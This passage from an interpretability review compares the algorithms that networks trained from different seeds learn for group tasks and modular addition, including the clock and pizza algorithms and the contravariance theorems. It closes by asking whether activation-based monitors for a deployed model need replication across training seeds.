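They then trained 50 networks on S₅ from different seeds. Most learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned others or more than two. They also trained feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used the same algorithm with varying sets of representations, which they call weak universality. Their results are evidence against strong universality, in which every run learns the same features and circuits.

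A feature that appears in only some seeds can still appear at a stable rate. None of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional representation of S₅, so the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 6%. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than feed-forward networks. The architecture is therefore more likely to affect how many representations a network learns than whether it learns any particular one.

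Later work disputes the algorithm itself. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and found circuits based on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. The circuits work out the answer using cosets, shifted copies of a subgroup that divide the full group into equal parts. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) offered another description, the "ρ-set circuit", and checked it with mathematical proofs.

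This disagreement is about how to describe similarly trained networks, not about seeds. The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues show that the networks need the information in certain directions, but are weaker evidence about how the networks compute with it. Researchers can't settle whether the mechanism replicates if they don't agree on what it is.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, is the simplest group task and has caused a similar dispute. A network can place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the number of positions on the clock and k is a whole number called the frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer adds the two angles and gets the answer from their sum.

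In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm and described another, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint's direction indicates the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so the network can't use this circle to distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

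The two algorithms give each possible answer c a different score:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Only the pizza score depends on the difference between a and b, and Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the algorithms apart. In a transformer whose attention gave both inputs equal weight, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs from single circles, while the clock formula explained about 75%. A transformer with ordinary learned attention showed the clock pattern instead.

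They next mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention used the pizza algorithm and those with mostly learned attention used the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks switched to the clock only at a larger share of learned attention. Someone who trained many seeds at one setting, far from the boundary, would probably have found the same algorithm every time and might have concluded that transformers in general add this way.

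The choice of runs also matters. Zhong and colleagues based this comparison on networks with circular embeddings (the vectors that stand for the numbers), but by their strict criterion only 34.31% of their successful one-layer transformers had them. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later work. Any unified account has to cover these non-circular runs too. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a "robust empirical regularity" of studies of modular addition.

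### Are they the same algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza aren't really different algorithms. They looked at all first-layer neurons with the same frequency together. The input to each such neuron is roughly

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts specific to the neuron. If the two shifts are equal, this is a weighted sum of just two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the two points added together, and they fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons need four quantities, which form a torus (the surface of a ring).

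Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both a clock and a pizza network, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance within a group of neurons, so both had the disc. A feed-forward network that received the two vectors side by side had the torus instead, and four dimensions each explained about 25% of the variance. They conclude that a true clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

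Two networks can start a calculation in the same way but differ later. Zhong and colleagues studied two such networks. The outputs of one depend strongly on the difference between a and b, while the outputs of the other hardly depend on it.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a broader description in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, starting from the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The researchers argue that networks do something similar but less exact. Each frequency indicates a set of likely answers, and the correct answer is the one in every set.

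Networks use several frequencies because a single one barely separates the correct answer from its closest rival. With 59 positions and one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest rival scores 0.994. McCracken and colleagues prove that random frequencies give the correct answer a clear lead if their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of positions. By their formula, five frequencies have a 90% chance of putting the correct answer at least 0.5 ahead of every rival.

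Broad descriptions are easier to satisfy, so one that fits every network is only interesting if it could have failed to fit. This one makes predictions that can fail, such as that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. The number did grow this way in the clock, pizza and feed-forward networks that McCracken and colleagues trained.

### The answer depends on the level of description

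For modular addition, the same networks can agree or disagree depending on what a researcher compares:

| What the researcher compares | Across seeds | Across architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether several frequencies jointly single out the answer | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Whether the network uses nearly all frequencies or only a few | Same | Differs |
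| Which frequencies it uses | Differs | Differs |

The middle row is the best evidence about architecture, because the property is stable across seeds but changes with the architecture. Feed-forward networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about half as many frequencies as there are positions (29 for 59 positions). McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second layer or learned embeddings sharply reduces the number of frequencies.

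The last row has a mathematical explanation. If the number of positions is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant rearranges the numbers and turns one frequency into another, but leaves the rule for addition unchanged. So no frequency is better than the rest, and with random starting weights and training pairs, which ones a run uses depends only on chance. If two runs each used three of the 29 frequencies, and every set of three were equally likely, they would use the same three once in 3,654 cases.

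Natural language has far fewer exact symmetries of this kind. No rearrangement of English words turns medical text into legal text and leaves everything else unchanged. A language model's features may therefore be less arbitrary than those learned on group tasks.

### When a task might force agreement

Yamins and Nayebi argue that we should expect agreement when a task is hard enough. Their theory is a more precise version of the contravariance principle, an older idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike.

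Their first theorem concerns two networks whose activations in two successive layers match up to a linear map and an offset. Such a map could mix all the units, but ReLU changes slope where a unit's input crosses zero, and these changes affect the next layer. If one network's units were mixtures of the other's, the slope changes would occur in different places, and the next layers would no longer match. The individual units must therefore correspond, apart from their order and scale.

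This applies only to units whose nonlinearity affects the task. If a layer has d units and no network can solve the task with fewer than m such units in that layer, at least m/d of the units must match. For example, if the layer has 4,096 units and the task requires at least 3,000, at least 73% would match.

A second theorem assumes a match only between the final layers. The match then extends backwards through the network, one layer at a time, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". The networks must be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates what others do, and their weights must avoid certain exceptional values. Weights drawn evenly from all possible values would almost never take these, but training doesn't draw weights evenly, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptional values.

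Real networks never match exactly, so they also derive a version that allows for errors. It guarantees that the share of units in a layer that match with accuracy θ is at least

1 − e² · (L₁L₂…Lₖ)² / ((1 − θ)² · d),

where e is the mismatch at the final layer, k is the number of steps back to the layer in question, and each L limits how much an error can grow in one step. These limits multiply. With ten steps, L = 2 at each, e = 0.01, θ = 0.9 and 4,096 units, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the limits for real architectures.

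The studies of GPT-2 show why the assumptions matter. For transformers, the theory predicts that units will match across runs inside the feed-forward layers but not in the residual stream. Yet few feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 have close counterparts in other runs. This doesn't refute the theorems, because the models have near-duplicate neurons and so aren't minimal, and replicates whose predictions differ don't match exactly in their final layers. But if these conditions fail in ordinary language models, the theorems don't show that those models must agree.

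Some evidence does fit the general idea. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained on harder tasks behaved more similarly across seeds, even though their weights differed more. Modular addition is loosely constrained, because a network can solve it with many different sets of frequencies, so the theory would predict differences between runs.

If the theory is right, agreement across seeds is also weaker evidence about the architecture. The theory's proof extends to networks of different depths and widths, so agreement would come mainly from the task. Finding the medical direction in every Pythia replicate would then be stronger evidence about the task of predicting English text than about Pythia.

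### Does a monitor for one model need replication?

Bali and colleagues call the robustness of circuits across training runs an "essential yet underappreciated prerequisite for scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems as they become too capable for people to check directly). They argue that a circuit without this robustness is a poor basis for decisions in areas such as healthcare or finance.

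The opposing argument is that a monitor only has to work on the model it monitors. Suppose a company deploys one model with fixed weights and uses a direction in layer 12 to flag medical advice. If the direction flags such advice reliably on new inputs, it doesn't matter that a replicate would need a different direction. Tests on the deployed model are also more informative for this purpose than tests on replicates, because results on replicates can't prove whether the monitor works on the deployed model.

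This argument seems right for a narrow claim about one fixed model. The claim still needs good evidence that the monitor works on new inputs, on the kinds of text it will be used on, and with other analysis seeds if building it involves any randomness. But requiring replication across new training seeds would rule out monitors for the largest models, which nobody outside a few companies could retrain even once, and the difficulty of retraining a model has little to do with whether its monitor works.

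The position of Bali and colleagues fits broader claims, such as a company's claim that its method will produce a working monitor for any model of a certain kind. One success is little evidence for that claim, so the method has to succeed on several replicates. The same applies to a safety argument written before training, because the model it concerns doesn't exist yet.

Retraining from a new seed moves a monitor from the first case to the second. The old direction will probably fail in the new model's coordinates, and the old head or neuron may have no counterpart. Further training of the same model can rotate its coordinates, which is also a reason to test the monitor again. A new model with a different architecture or training text also needs a new search. Wilam's results suggest that a list of concepts may carry over from one model to another, but that the layers to monitor may not.

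In these cases, only the procedure for building a monitor has to replicate, which is a weaker requirement than finding the same heads in every run. A procedure that produces a working monitor in nine of ten replicates, each time from different heads, could still be useful if tests on each new model reveal when it has failed.

Testing a claim about the world requires new data as well as new seeds. When a model seems to reveal the mechanism of a disease, ten replicates can rule out an accident of one seed, but all ten learned from the same patient records. If one hospital recorded its sickest patients in a particular format, every replicate could learn to rely on that format, and only data from elsewhere would expose the mistake.
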